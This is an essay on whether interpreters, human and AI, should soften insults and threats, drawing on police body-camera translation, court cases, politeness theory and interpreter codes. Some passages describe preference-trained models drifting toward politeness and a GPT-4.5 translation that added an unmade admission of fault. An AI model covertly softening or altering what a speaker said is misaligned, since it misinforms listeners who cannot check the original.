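# Should AI interpreters soften hostile words? Fidelity and smoothing between opposing parties

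## Interpreting between hostile parties, by people and by AI

An interpreter translates speech between people who don't share a language. Often those people want the same thing, such as a diagnosis or a signed contract. Sometimes they are at odds, like a police officer and a driver, two sides of a lawsuit, or delegations from countries at war, and one may insult or threaten the other. Suppose a tenant tells a landlord, "You're a thief, and you'll be sorry you came." The interpreter can say exactly that in the landlord's language, or can say that the tenant finds the charges unfair and would like the visit to end. The first version keeps the force of the original, meaning what the words do (accuse, threaten) and how strongly they do it. The second is softer, and a landlord who hears only that version does not know that the tenant has threatened him.

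Human interpreters have professional codes that bear on whether to soften hostile words. AI systems now do some of the same work, and the people who build and train them determine in advance whether they soften, whether or not those people have considered the question.

The speaker uses the source language and the listener hears the target language. The rendering is what the interpreter says or writes in the target language. The international standard ISO 23155 defines interpreting as rendering spoken or signed information "conveying both the meaning and language register" of the source, as quoted in *Machine interpreting* (2026) by Anja Rütten, a professor of interpreting studies in Cologne. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Law Enforcement Planning Tool*, a template for police language policies, has a shorter definition, in which the interpreter converts speech orally into another language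 "while retaining the same meaning."

The difference between the two definitions matters for hostile speech. Register is the level of language, from crude or colloquial to formal. "Get lost" and "I must ask you to leave" make roughly the same demand in different registers. An interpreter who turns the first into the second arguably meets the Justice Department's definition, but not the ISO one.

Softening hostile words can tempt interpreters because it protects face, the public self-image that a person wants others to respect. The sociologist Erving Goffman developed the concept in the 1950s, and the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson later divided it into the want for approval and the want for freedom to act. An insult attacks the want for approval, while a threat mainly attacks the want for freedom. A softened rendering protects the listener's face and also the speaker's, since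 the speaker comes across as more reasonable than he was.

People interpret in two main modes. In consecutive interpreting, the speaker stops after one or more sentences and the interpreter then translates them. In simultaneous interpreting, the interpreter talks while the speaker is still talking, a few seconds behind. Rütten stresses how different the simultaneous task is, because the interpreter has to start without knowing how the text, or even the sentence, will end. A consecutive interpreter hears the whole of a hostile outburst before choosing any words, and so has time to reconsider them or to lose the nerve to say them. A simultaneous interpreter may translate an insult before the end of the sentence turns it into a joke.

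In either mode, the two parties can rarely check the result, because neither knows both what was said and what was conveyed. A listener may notice a raised voice or a clenched jaw but can't tell from it which words were left out. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a post on an interpreter's blog, retells a case from October 2017 in which the error made the words harsher. A Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with an Arabic morning greeting, which Facebook's automatic translation turned into "attack them" in Hebrew. Israeli police arrested the man and questioned him for several hours. According to reports at the time, no Arabic-speaking officer had looked at the original first. That was a written translation, so the source text stayed on the screen for anyone who could read it, whereas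 speech can be checked afterward only if someone records it.

### How AI interpreting works

According to Rütten, most current systems work in three steps. A speech recognizer turns the speaker's voice into text, a translation program translates the text into the target language, and a synthetic voice reads the result aloud. Rütten also looks ahead to end-to-end models that translate speech into speech without an intermediate text stage.

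Tone can be lost at every step, from speech recognition to translation to the synthetic voice. Speech recognition loses the most, because an ordinary transcript doesn't record pitch, loudness, pace or a contemptuous pause. In A&E Crime + Investigation's *AI Is Appearing On Police Body Cameras*, Logan Seacrest of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, warns of this effect in AI-written police reports, which also start from a transcript: "a suspect's sarcastic compliance might be misread as full cooperation." Developers can also set some recognizers to mask swear words, which removes them before translation begins. The translation system then has to choose how formal and how strong the wording should be from the text alone. Finally, an even, pleasant synthetic voice can leave the listener unsure whether a perfectly translated threat was a threat.

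An end-to-end system could in principle do better, because it can still use the anger in the speaker's voice when it produces the output. Whether the output keeps that anger depends on the training recordings. A model trained mostly on calm speech paired with calm speech has had few examples from which to learn anything else.

Rütten doubts that what AI systems do should be called interpreting. In her account, an interpreter decides on a wording from an understanding of what the speaker wants to say, and takes responsibility for it. She suggests "transcoding", the conversion of one code into another, as a more accurate word, though she uses the common term. Her point about understanding is hard to apply to current language models, which do choose among wordings according to context. Her point about responsibility is stronger because, unlike a body camera, a human interpreter in the room can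 be held to account for toning something down.

### Language models, preference training and toxicity classifiers

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The software uses these probabilities to pick one, adds it to the text, and repeats. If the text so far is a Spanish sentence and a request for English, the probable continuation is an English translation. But a hostile sentence usually has several defensible translations, some harsher than others. A Spanish insult might be translated as "idiot", "fool" or an obscenity. The choice depends on the probabilities, so anything that changes them can change the tone.

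Preference training deliberately changes how likely a language model is to give particular answers. In its common form, developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use many such judgments to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores answers. The difference between two answers' scores predicts how likely a person is to prefer one over the other. Equal scores mean an even chance, and in the standard formula a one-point lead means about a 73% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The developers then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Later versions of the method skip the reward model or take some of the judgments from other AI systems.

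A language model gets its manner from training on people's comparisons of an assistant's answers. Those people have good reasons to mark down rudeness, and most of the comparisons have nothing to do with translation. But the same model does the translating, so its interpreting can become more polite without anyone deciding that it should. Language models do tend towards politeness.

A toxicity classifier takes a piece of text and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely people are to find it rude or abusive. Developers use these scores to remove material from training data, block a model's output, or compare models. A standard classifier is a problem for interpreting because it scores the words without any information about whose words they are. A faithful rendering of a vile insult therefore gets a high score. If a developer blocks everything above 0.8, for example, the filter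 blocks the accurate rendering and lets a milder one through.

### Where people use it

Policing is the clearest current use of AI interpreting between people who may be at odds. Axon, the leading US supplier of police body cameras, piloted a real-time translation feature in early 2025, according to Stocktonia's *Stockton police roll out live AI language translation software for body cameras* (2026). Early adopters included the sheriff of Bexar County, Texas, and the police in Norwalk, Connecticut. Stockton, California, added the feature to more than 300 cameras in May 2026. CTV News' *Calgary police equip officers with body-worn cameras capable of real-time translation* (2026) reported Calgary's adoption in June. Delaware's state police followed in November, and Peters (2026), in *DSP adds real-time translation capabilities to body-worn cameras*, lists traffic stops among the intended uses.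 Price has slowed adoption. Sanchez (2026), in *State troopers use AI translation tech, costs prohibit other departments’ use*, reported that other departments in Delaware cannot afford the tool.

Police officers in Philadelphia press a button on their body cameras twice to start an AI assistant that translates in both directions. A sergeant explained in 6abc's *Philadelphia police adopt real-time body camera translation ahead of FIFA World Cup* (2026) that officers previously had to call the department's operations room, which connected them to an outside translation service. AI translation saves time. Stockton's only Arabic-speaking officer told Stocktonia that he had sometimes driven across town to interpret for colleagues.

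Demonstrations of AI interpreters tend to show friendly encounters. Philadelphia's featured a parent worried about a missing 12-year-old. KIRO 7's *Redmond officer uses A.I. bodycam to translate at traffic stop* (2026) shows a more typical encounter. An officer in Washington state stopped a driver for using his phone, switched the camera to Portuguese, and gave him a ticket. The driver had something to lose and had only the machine's translation to tell him what the officer was saying.

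Axon's representative in Stockton said the tool could remove the need for an interpreter. Calgary's police rules, published by the City of Calgary, are more cautious. Officers must tell people that the translation does not come from a certified interpreter, and they may not use the tool for formal witness statements. Its translations cannot be used in court unless a qualified human interpreter has reviewed and certified them.

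There is much less evidence of AI interpreting live in courtrooms, though a shortage of human interpreters creates pressure to use it. Cook County, which includes Chicago, has fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters, and Austin (2026), in *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice*, attributes the shortage to low pay, stress and the psychological toll of the job. NRPSI, a British register of interpreters, says in *Recent article regarding Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that speech recognition and automated translation are increasingly common in public services, and notes that the European Union's AI Act classes certain systems in public administration and justice as high-risk. Its case for human interpreters rests partly on their handling of emotion and power imbalances.

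In August 2026 the Delhi Assembly invited BHASHINI, an Indian government language program, to test live AI transcription and translation during its proceedings. The Speaker called it an evaluation, and *Delhi Assembly Tests BHASHINI AI Transcription* (IANS, 2026) described it as a first for an Indian legislature. In June, Motorola Solutions (2026), which sells equipment to emergency services, announced real-time translation for 911 response. Its press release is evidence that the product exists, but not of how well it serves callers.

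The published argument about war zones is mostly about whether to use AI interpreters at all. In *The False Hope Of AI For Warzone Language Needs*, Rahimi (2026) describes militaries that have run short of linguists. Fewer than 500 people across the British armed forces had professional proficiency in a foreign language in 2016, and in 2023 only three of eight active-duty US Army special operations formations met their language target. Rahimi expects this shortage to make AI attractive to planners, but argues against relying on it because it fabricates output, covers less common languages poorly and misses cultural nuance.

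### Two searches agreed through Google Translate

Two American drug cases show how much can depend on a translation. US police may search a car without a warrant if the driver consents, but the prosecution must prove that the consent was voluntary. In both cases the officer asked for consent through Google Translate, the driver appeared to agree, and the officer found drugs, but the court threw out the evidence.

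The first stop was in Kansas at about 3 a.m. on September 21, 2017. Trooper Ryan Wolting typed questions into his laptop, and Omar Cruz-Zamora, who had very limited English, read the Spanish translations off the screen. Wolting testified that he typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car" and pointed to his eyes and then to the vehicle. Google Translate translates the first wording as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which it translates back into English as "Can I find the car?" Cruz-Zamora answered with something like "yeah, go", and Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. A professional interpreter who reviewed the recording counted nine times that Cruz-Zamora indicated he did not understand.

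In June 2018 the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas suppressed the drugs in *United States v. Cruz-Zamora*. The translation was close to literal, but the judge could not tell whether the driver had given permission or had responded to what he took for a command. The government replied that the officer, Wolting, had relied on the translation in good faith, and that a person without Spanish could never tell whether any interpretation was accurate, even a live interpreter's. The second point is true of everyone who depends on an interpreter. The judge held that an officer could reasonably use the program to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to a search, especially when more reliable options were available. A year earlier, a Texas court had accepted another officer's reliance on Google Translate, but that officer had first asked in English, and the driver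 had opened the trunk.

In the second stop, in Pennsylvania on December 12, 2018, Trooper Jeremy Hoy and Vismani Canales Carmenates used a phone app for consecutive interpreting. They passed the phone back and forth, each recording his turn and waiting for the translation. If either paused mid-sentence, the app stopped recording and began to translate. It left many of Carmenates' answers untranslated and turned some long ones into nonsense, including a line about "a bear for the girl." Hoy then asked whether he could "see" the luggage, which held about 39 pounds of marijuana. Carmenates agreed, and later testified that he had thought the trooper only wanted to look at the bags from outside.

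In *Com. v. Carmenates* (Dubow, 2021), the Pennsylvania Superior Court upheld the suppression of that evidence, after a smaller panel of the same court had ruled against suppression. Trooper Hoy, not the machine, chose the milder word. Language was not the only problem. Hoy had kept Carmenates standing in the cold without a jacket, had not told him that he could refuse, and had left a Spanish consent form unused in the patrol car.

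A court can uphold a search even when the translation was bad. The case note *Google Translate is not constitutionally sufficient to attempt to get consent* covers a third ruling, from 2021, in which a federal court in Pennsylvania rejected consent obtained through the program but upheld the search on a separate ground.

All three rulings concern older software, so they are poor evidence of how accurately a 2026 body camera translates. They do show how much depends on having the original words. In Kansas nobody had kept the questions Wolting typed, so the court had the driver's answers on tape without knowing what he was answering. Calgary's cameras start recording automatically when an officer turns translation on, so a human interpreter can at least compare the translation with the original afterwards. The driver at the roadside still has to answer based on the translation alone.

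## What a rendering can keep and how it can soften

As in the Kansas search, a rendering can keep one part of an utterance and lose another. Judging whether an interpreter has softened an utterance requires names for its parts.

An invented example makes them easier to see. Two groups of armed villagers are disputing a well. The elder of one group says to the leader of the other, in a language the leader doesn't know (the English here is a word-for-word gloss):

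> You are a liar and the son of a liar. Take your men off the well by Friday or we will. A guest who breaks the bowl does not eat twice.

The content is the elder's claim that the leader lies and his father lied, and his demand that the leader's men leave the well by Friday. The force is accusation, demand and threat. The register is blunt, with no title and no "please", until the proverb, which is more dignified. The emotion is anger, perhaps contempt, and much of it is in the elder's voice. The words also affect the leader's face, since they shame him and his father, probably in front of the leader's own men.

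Fidelity means keeping the content, force, register and emotion of what was said. It is harder to promise that an insult will make the listener lose face, because someone who has heard worse may only laugh. But an interpreter can give the listener the same grounds for offence as if they had understood the original.

### Content and force

The distinction between content and force comes from philosophy. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), J. L. Austin argued that people use sentences to perform acts such as promising, warning and ordering. He used the term "illocutionary force" for the kind of act that someone performs in saying something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future," which a listener can understand word for word without knowing whether it is a prediction, a command or a threat. On the usual philosophical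 view, a sentence and its translation share the same content but may differ in force. If the speaker meant that sentence as a threat, an interpreter who rendered it as a cheerful prediction would preserve its content but not its force.

Force also comes in degrees. John Searle, a student of Austin's, and Daniel Vanderveken divided it into seven components in 1985, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Four of them matter most for softening:

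- the point of the act, such as getting somebody to do something
- the strength with which the speaker pursues that point (insisting is stronger than requesting)
- the way the speaker achieves it (a command relies on authority and a request does not)
- the strength of the feeling that the speaker expresses (imploring expresses a stronger desire than requesting)

The other three concern what an act can be about, what has to be true for it to work, and which state of mind it expresses. An interpreter who renders "Take your men off the well" as "We would like your men to leave the well" keeps the point but reduces its strength and removes the claim to authority. Leaving out "or we will" as well turns the threat into a wish.

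Insults fit this scheme badly. The encyclopedia's definition counts something as a speech act only if a person can do it by meaning that he is doing it. Promising meets that test, but insulting doesn't, because saying "I hereby insult you" doesn't insult anyone. By that definition, the elder performs an accusation, and the insult is a matter of its effect. In everyday usage, which is looser, insulting is something the elder does, and this view is more practical for interpreting. He chose "son of a liar" to wound, so an interpreter who conveys only an allegation of dishonesty drops most of what he was doing. Still, the stricter definition helps explain why an insult is harder to convey than a demand, since the interpreter has to find words that wound in another language.

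People also use words to act indirectly. "You're standing on my foot" is literally a statement about a foot, but most people who hear it on a crowded train take it as a demand to move. The proverb about the bowl is also indirect, since it is literally about guests.

### Formal and functional equivalence

Translators face a similar problem. Eugene Nida, an American linguist who worked on Bible translation, described two kinds of equivalence in a 1964 book (excerpted with critical commentary on the website Bible Research). In formal equivalence, the translator matches the form and content of the original as closely as possible. In dynamic equivalence, the translator tries to give the new audience the same relationship to the message that the original audience had. Nida's example is the instruction in Romans to greet one another "with a holy kiss". A formal translation keeps the kiss and explains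 it in a footnote, while J. B. Phillips's English version, an example of dynamic equivalence, has "a hearty handshake all around".

Softening departs from the words for the listener's sake, as dynamic equivalence does, but it fails Nida's test of equivalent effect. If the elder's words would enrage a man who understood them, a rendering that leaves him calm has not had an equivalent effect. Nida also required a translation to reflect "the meaning and intent of the source", and a pleasant rendering would misrepresent the elder's intent.

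Nida's test is hard to apply. House (2001), in *Translation Quality Assessment*, objects that nobody has found a way to measure an equivalent response, and that attempts to do so largely ignore the source text. Interpreting adds another difficulty. Nida compares the responses of two audiences, but the elder is addressing only the leader, who doesn't speak the elder's language. The interpreter therefore has no original response to match and can only guess how the leader would have reacted if he had understood the elder's words.

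House's alternative is functional equivalence, which means that a translation should serve the same function in its setting as the original did in its own. An analyst identifies that function by examining the text instead of polling readers. The analysis covers the subject matter, the channel (speech or writing, monologue or exchange), and what House calls tenor. Tenor includes the power and social distance between the people involved, the speaker's emotional stance, and the level of formality. Softening mainly affects tenor. "It would be helpful if your men could leave by Friday" is about the same well and the same men, but an analyst of tenor would notice that the elder now sounds like a colleague.

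The different kinds of fidelity can conflict. Felberg and Šarić (2017), in *Interpreting Impoliteness*, retell a courtroom example in which a Spanish-speaking witness said he had come in 1969 and added "Haga la cuenta", a neutral request to do the sum. The interpreter said, "I came in '69, YOU figure it out," and people in the courtroom laughed. The interpreter had kept the imperative, but with a stressed "you" it is rude in English. A phrase like "you can work it out from that" would have dropped the imperative but kept the neutral force. With the proverb, an interpreter who keeps the bowl may leave the leader puzzled, while "You've worn out your welcome" is clear but loses the image and the dignity. Between hostile parties, force should usually take priority, because the listener needs to know what he has to respond to.

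### The same word at two weights

A word can be a mild tease in one culture and a grave insult in another. Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, looked for the reasons why people phrase polite speech in such similar ways across languages. Part of their answer is a formula for the weight of a face-threatening act, meaning anything a person says that puts someone's face at risk. Hoebe (2001), in *Predicting Politeness Strategies in English Conversation*, sets it out. In simplified notation it is:

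W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how serious the culture considers the act. Brown and Levinson did not assign numbers to these variables. Hoebe scored D and P from 0 to 3 and R from 1 to 3.

In an example with invented numbers on that scale, a man calls an acquaintance a donkey. They don't know each other well (D = 2), and the acquaintance has a little power over him (P = 1). In the speaker's culture, parents call clumsy children donkeys, so R = 1 and the weight is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. In the listener's culture, the word is a serious insult, so R = 3 and the weight is 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. A literal rendering therefore makes the remark harsher. An interpreter who wants to keep the weight at 4 has to choose a milder word than "donkey" in the listener's language, and that choice is not softening. In the opposite direction,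 a literal rendering would lower the weight of a serious insult from 6 to 4.

The formula shouldn't be used for much more than this. Its numbers are ranks, so a 6 is not one and a half times as insulting as a 4. Hoebe tested the formula on three radio plays by Tom Stoppard, comparing the politeness it predicted with what the characters said. She found a correlation of 0.85, but she had first multiplied both sets of scores by each character's number of utterances, which would by itself raise the correlation. In scenes with fewer than ten utterances, the predictions differed significantly from what the characters did. One exception she gives is a boss who has lost all patience with an employee and, when the man arrives soaking wet in pyjamas, fires him with no concern for his face. People who insult each other through an interpreter have often lost patience too, so the formula may also fail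 for them.

W also does not measure how much an insult hurts. P is the hearer's power over the speaker, so a police officer's insult to a driver gets a lower weight than the same insult from the driver to the officer, even though the driver may well be hurt more.

### Whose "I" it is

Professional interpreters normally speak in the first person. When the elder says "we will", the interpreter also says "we will", and nobody expects the interpreter to act on it. Goffman, the sociologist behind the concept of face, explained this by splitting the speaker into several roles, which Goodwin (2004) lists in *Participation*. The animator produces the talk, the author composes the words, and the principal is socially responsible for what they say. A figure is a character who appears in the talk. According to the EMCA Wiki, a reference site on the study of conversation, one person is commonly animator,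 author and principal together in ordinary conversation. But when a press officer reads out a minister's statement that an aide wrote, the press officer is only the animator.

Goffman mentioned interpreters once in the essay where he set this out. Mead, in *Action and Interaction in Interpreting*, quotes the remark, which describes simultaneous translation as speaking "for someone else and in someone else's words". The interpreter does speak for someone else, but it is doubtful that the words are someone else's, because the interpreter chooses every word the listener hears. The interpreter is therefore an author as well as the animator. The elder is still the principal, and the "I" is his. When a body camera translates, the language model is the author and the synthetic voice is the animator, but the person who made a threat is still responsible for it.

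Softening makes a principal answerable for words he would not endorse. Suppose the interpreter turns the elder's "or we will" into "or there may be difficulties", and the elder's men attack on Saturday. The leader will say that nobody warned him, although the elder will be sure that he gave a warning.

Interpreters sometimes step out of the first person. In Mead's example, a speaker corrects a figure halfway through a sentence, and the interpreter says "sorry, four, the speaker is now saying" to avoid blame for the muddle. "He says that you are a liar" creates the same distance from an insult. In Goffman's terms, the elder has become a figure in the interpreter's own talk, and the interpreter is now the principal of a report about him. Stepping out can also be innocent, as when it makes clear which of several people is speaking. *Interpreters as laminated speakers*, a study of video-recorded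 encounters, found that interpreters also use gestures, head movements and gaze to show whose utterance they are rendering. A camera clipped to an officer's chest can't use these cues, so it has to show this with its voice or with text on a screen.

### Ways of softening

There are many ways to soften even a sentence as short as "You are a liar."

| Form | What the listener gets | What is missing |
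|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nothing; the interpreter starts with the well | The accusation |
| Euphemism | "You have not been straight with us." | The bluntness and most of the insult |
| Hedging | "It seems to me that you may be lying." | The certainty |
| Added courtesy | "With respect, sir, you are a liar." | The contempt |
| Reported speech | "He says that you are a liar." | The direct confrontation |
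| Calmer voice | "You are a liar," in an even tone | The anger |
| Refusal | "I can't translate that." | Everything except the fact that he spoke |

Working interpreters report most of these. In 2014 Felberg and Šarić sent a survey to all 1,174 interpreters on Norway's national register and received 286 replies in the main study. Among the 69 answers they analysed about handling impoliteness, the most common approach, with 39 examples, was to find equally rude equivalents. Others admitted to softening. One interpreter ignores impolite words and forgets them straight after the job. Another interprets rude remarks "away" by choosing less rude wording, and a third raises his or her voice along with an angry speaker, "but not as high as the one talking". These are self-reports from people who had agreed to guidelines against leaving anything out, so the survey is better evidence that these habits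 exist than of how common they are.

Munyangeyo (2015), in *Working at cross-purposes in interpreting through doublespeak*, quotes Roderick Jones, an EU conference interpreter, on a French speaker who was very crude about other delegations. Jones said an honest English version would have needed four-letter words, but he thought an interpreter was entitled to "tone it down a little bit" to avoid upsetting people. Small adjustments can add up when interpreters translate one another's output. Mead warns that an interpreter who gets too good at improving a speech may change its substance, and that the danger grows when colleagues translate the improved version into further languages.

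Whether the listener knows about a change matters as much as its size. Softening is covert if at least one party doesn't know about it, and open if all parties have been told. A euphemism is usually covert, since a listener who hears "You have not been straight with us" can't tell that the original was ruder. When an interpreter openly refuses to translate a remark, the listener at least knows that something is missing. But interpreters can also disguise a refusal. One of the Norwegian interpreters described a client who called a child welfare officer a whore. The interpreter asked the client to repeat it, the client said "nothing", and the interpreter told the officer that the interpreter had not understood. Of the two parties, only the client knew what had happened.

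Some interpreters describe the insult instead of translating it. One tells the listener that "he directs bad words towards you", and the listener often replies that there is no need to translate them. The exact words are lost, but the listener knows about the insult and has chosen not to hear it. Another interpreter apologizes in advance, explains that everything has to be interpreted as it was said, and then interprets all of it. This unrequested disclaimer leaves the rendering complete, though the apology may soften the insult somewhat or make the listener expect something worse.

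### Adaptation, mediation, moderation and error

Cultural adaptation changes the wording so that the listener gets the right impression of the speaker. House describes a "cultural filter" through which a translator adjusts a text to the new readers' habits of communication. She applies it in what she calls covert translation, where the result reads like an original. (Her "covert" has nothing to do with concealing hostility.)

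Adaptation and added courtesy can be hard to separate. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, had OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 translate five emails from American English into Japanese, each written by an employee to a supervisor. When asked only to translate, the model kept first names and added a Japanese honorific such as -san. This is adaptation, because a first name alone is friendly in an American office but can offend a Japanese supervisor, and the writer meant no offence.

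With a longer prompt that explained Japanese business etiquette, the model went further. In one email, an American asked for two more days to finish a report because a dashboard was out of date. The Japanese version added "my failure to check properly", which shifted the blame to the writer. Tenzer and colleagues count the phrase as a shift towards Japanese norms, and it may well be good manners, but it is also an admission that the writer never made. The model had been told to show humility, so this is not evidence that it would do so without instruction, and five emails are a small sample. Still, they suggest a way to tell adapting from softening. An interpreter has adapted the message if a listener, judging it by the norms of his own culture, would correctly understand what the speaker claims, wants and feels. The interpreter has softened it if the listener would think the speaker friendlier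 or humbler than the speaker was.

A mediator may also rephrase one side's words for the other, but the parties know this and have usually agreed to it. An interpreter who softens covertly does part of a mediator's job without that agreement. Munyangeyo views softening more favourably. He thinks interpreting includes mediation, and that euphemism can make a truth less controversial "without denying its nature". One of his examples is "passed away" for "died", which works because the listener learns the same fact from either phrase. The same reasoning doesn't apply to threats, because the listener also needs to know how strong the words were.

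When a platform moderates content, it can delete an insult so that neither the target nor anyone else sees it, but an interpreter can only keep the insult from the listener. The speaker has still said it and will expect an answer.

Plain errors can, in principle, go in either direction. A tired interpreter or a weak model might turn a threat into an ordinary remark, or the reverse. One lost threat is therefore weak evidence of softening, while a consistent pattern of weaker renderings is stronger evidence. But dropping words at random also weakens most of what people say, so a fair comparison checks whether hostile passages are omitted more often than neutral ones. An evaluator can count lost force as an error whatever its cause.

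Sharpening makes a rendering harsher than the original. Facebook's "attack them" was an extreme case, and "YOU figure it out" was a small one. An interpreter's tone of voice alone can sharpen a statement. Munyangeyo quotes an interpreter who worked at a child abuse trial and believed the defendant was guilty. When the judge read out the prison term, the interpreter may have translated every word correctly, but out of relief delivered it "loudly and emphatically".

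### The quarrel over the well

A faithful rendering of the elder's speech might run:

> You're a liar, and your father was a liar too. Take your men off the well by Friday, or we'll take them off. A guest who breaks the bowl doesn't eat twice.

Even this rendering loses something, because in the elder's language "son of a liar" may be a stock insult that nobody hears as a claim about anyone's father. Spelled out, it becomes a deliberate charge against a particular man, which is slightly sharper. The threat comes through well, because "we'll take them off" leaves open how, as the elder did. "We'll drive them off by force" would have sharpened it.

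The rendering keeps the proverb's image and its implied claim that the leader is a guest and the well belongs to his hosts. It also keeps the ambiguity about whether the guest who doesn't eat twice has lost only his welcome or something more. But the elder's own people presumably know the saying, while the leader hears a riddle. The interpreter could add that it is a saying about people who abuse hospitality, and should then make clear that the explanation is the interpreter's own. The interpreter's voice also has to carry some of the anger, or the whole speech will sound bureaucratic.

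A softened rendering might run:

> I feel that you haven't been honest with us. We would ask that your men leave the well by the end of the week, to avoid any difficulties. We have always valued hospitality.

The rendering turns the charge of lying into a feeling about honesty, drops the mention of the father, and makes the order a request. "The end of the week" might mean Saturday or Sunday, so a piece of plain content is lost, and men could die because of the difference. "To avoid any difficulties" leaves out who would cause them, so the leader can't tell that the elder has promised to do so. The proverb withdrew the elder's hospitality, but the rendering makes it a compliment to that hospitality. It also replaces the anger with a diplomat's register, and the leader's face is saved, as was presumably intended.

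An interpreter could also soften only the insult: "You haven't been honest with us. Take your men off the well by Friday, or we'll take them off." The leader doesn't hear the contempt or the slur on his father, but he still hears the demand, the deadline and the threat.

The damage from the fully softened version continues into the next turn. The leader has heard a courteous request, so he may reply that he will think about it. The elder, who has just insulted the leader's father and issued an ultimatum, may take this casual reply for cowardice or contempt, though the leader has shown neither.

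## What interpreters' codes of ethics say about softening

The interpreter at the well would have broken the code of the Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators (AUSIT) by giving the fully softened rendering, had the interpreter been a member. The same rendering would not clearly have broken any clause in the 2018 code of the International Association of Conference Interpreters (AIIC).

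Professional bodies write codes of ethics for their members, and courts and hospitals write them for the interpreters they use. Maurizio Viezzi of the University of Trieste compares more than 20 of these documents in a chapter of Pokorn, Viezzi and Radanović Felberg's *Teacher Education for Community Interpreting and Intercultural Mediation* (2020). All of them require accuracy and forbid additions, omissions and distortions. These rules alone don't settle whether interpreters may soften, because an interpreter who renders "You are a liar" as "You have not been straight with us" can claim to have added nothing and left nothing out. Whether a code covers softening depends on whether it also mentions tone, emotion, register or force.

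### The Australian ban

AUSIT's code (2012) forbids softening in two places. Its section on impartiality states that interpreters and translators "do not soften, strengthen or alter the messages being conveyed." Clause Int4, which applies only to interpreters, requires them to maintain the speakers' emotions and not to "soften or enhance the force of messages conveyed or language used." This clause covers both the elder's threat and his choice of words, and sharpening them would breach it as much as softening them would.

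Viezzi finds it curious that the first ban comes under impartiality, since it seems to belong with accuracy. Between opponents, though, softening can favor one side, as when the interpreter made the elder sound reasonable. Treating softening as bias doesn't explain what is wrong with toning down both men equally, which would be impartial and would still misinform each of them about the other. AUSIT avoids this problem by listing Int4 under completeness.

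Clause Int5 covers obvious untruths. If the leader says he has no men at the well while four of them stand behind him, the interpreter must convey the denial as confidently as he made it.

AUSIT also bars interpreters from giving advice or guidance while they interpret. But some interpreters have a second role in the conversation, and clause Int14 requires them to make clear when they are interpreting and not to "switch roles without notice." A bilingual village official could therefore interpret the elder's ultimatum in full, announce that he was now speaking for himself, and urge both men to calm down.

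Translators have another option under clause T6, which has them alert the client to discriminatory language in a text, or to wording that would defeat the text's purpose in the other culture. If the client is also the author, he can then do any softening himself before anyone else reads the text. The clause doesn't apply when the client needs an exact reproduction, such as a certified document. AUSIT has no matching clause for interpreters, presumably because their listener is already waiting for an answer and may have heard the speaker shouting.

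### Why courts forbid toning down

Indiana Courts' *Interpreter Code of Conduct and Procedure & Disciplinary Process* (2021) states that an interpreter "is not to tone down, improve, summarize, or edit any statements", and must choose the most accurate word even if it is vulgar. The interpreter's voice must convey the speaker's tone and emotions without mimicking them. Interpreters must also tell non-English speakers in advance that they will interpret every comment, which would include a muttered insult about the judge.

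The National Center for State Courts, a US organization, gave the reasons for such rules in a model code it published in 1995. The *Code of Responsibility for Interpreters* of Fairfax County, Virginia, follows it closely. Interpreters must ensure that the English proceedings "reflect precisely what was said", and must also put the person who doesn't speak English "on an equal footing with those who understand English."

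The two reasons apply to different directions of interpreting. The need for an accurate record applies to what a witness says, because the court keeps the English version, and softening it falsifies the evidence. Equal footing applies to what everybody else says. If the interpreter softens a prosecutor's sneer, the defendant doesn't learn how hostile the questions are, which a defendant who speaks English would notice.

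Mikkelson (2008) warns in *Evolving Views of the Court Interpreter's Role* that an interpreter who edits out offensive language could have a disastrous effect on a case. She is just as worried about judges who take accuracy to mean word-for-word translation, which the model code rejects wherever it would distort the meaning. In one case she cites, an interpreter translated a word from an African language literally as "arrow" when the speaker meant "gun", and the court wrongly acquitted the defendant. Literal translation can therefore weaken a statement even when the interpreter doesn't mean to soften it.

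The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia demanded even more in its 1999 code, which required interpreters to convey the speaker's wording, the whole message and any non-verbal clue with complete neutrality. Viezzi thinks this is too much, especially for community interpreters (those who work in public services such as hospitals), some of whom aren't highly proficient in one of their two languages. He has a point about ability. An interpreter who knows only one word for "liar" in the target language can't choose between a harsh one and a mild one, so a flat rendering isn't always deliberate softening.

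### Conference interpreters and Jean Herbert's advice

The 2018 version of AIIC's *Code of professional ethics* mostly covers secrecy, competence and working conditions. Members must keep secret what they learn at closed meetings and turn down work they aren't qualified for. They should insist on seeing the speaker directly, except in unusual circumstances. The code has no clause on fidelity or tone. Its closest provision is a promise to work "with all due professionalism", which it doesn't define.

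AIIC may have changed this since. AIIC's online library dates the code August 16, 2023, and AIIC's *Basic texts and governance* describes it as covering confidentiality "and other ethical principles." A University of Leeds report on a May 2025 talk by an AIIC interpreter includes accuracy among the code's subjects, but this second-hand summary is not enough to establish that AIIC has added a clause on fidelity, let alone one on softening. Conference interpreters also have ISO 23155, the standard for their branch of the profession, which requires them to convey register as well as meaning.

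Interpreters also have a tradition that favors some softening. In a 1950s handbook, Jean Herbert, a famous interpreter and trainer, advised interpreters to soften certain offensive phrases. An interpreter who did not, he wrote, "does not fulfil his real mission." Magdalena Bartłomiejczyk, who has studied how interpreters handle insults in the European Parliament, quotes the advice in an article for the Chartered Institute of Linguists.

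Herbert limited his advice to phrases that "may go further than the speaker intended or realised." A delegate who doesn't realize how offensive a word will sound abroad hasn't meant to insult anyone, so a milder rendering may be the faithful one, as with the man who called his acquaintance a donkey. The elder at the well meant every word, so Herbert's advice, read strictly, doesn't cover him. But an interpreter who sees peacemaking as the "real mission" could easily decide that an angry speaker didn't quite mean what he said.

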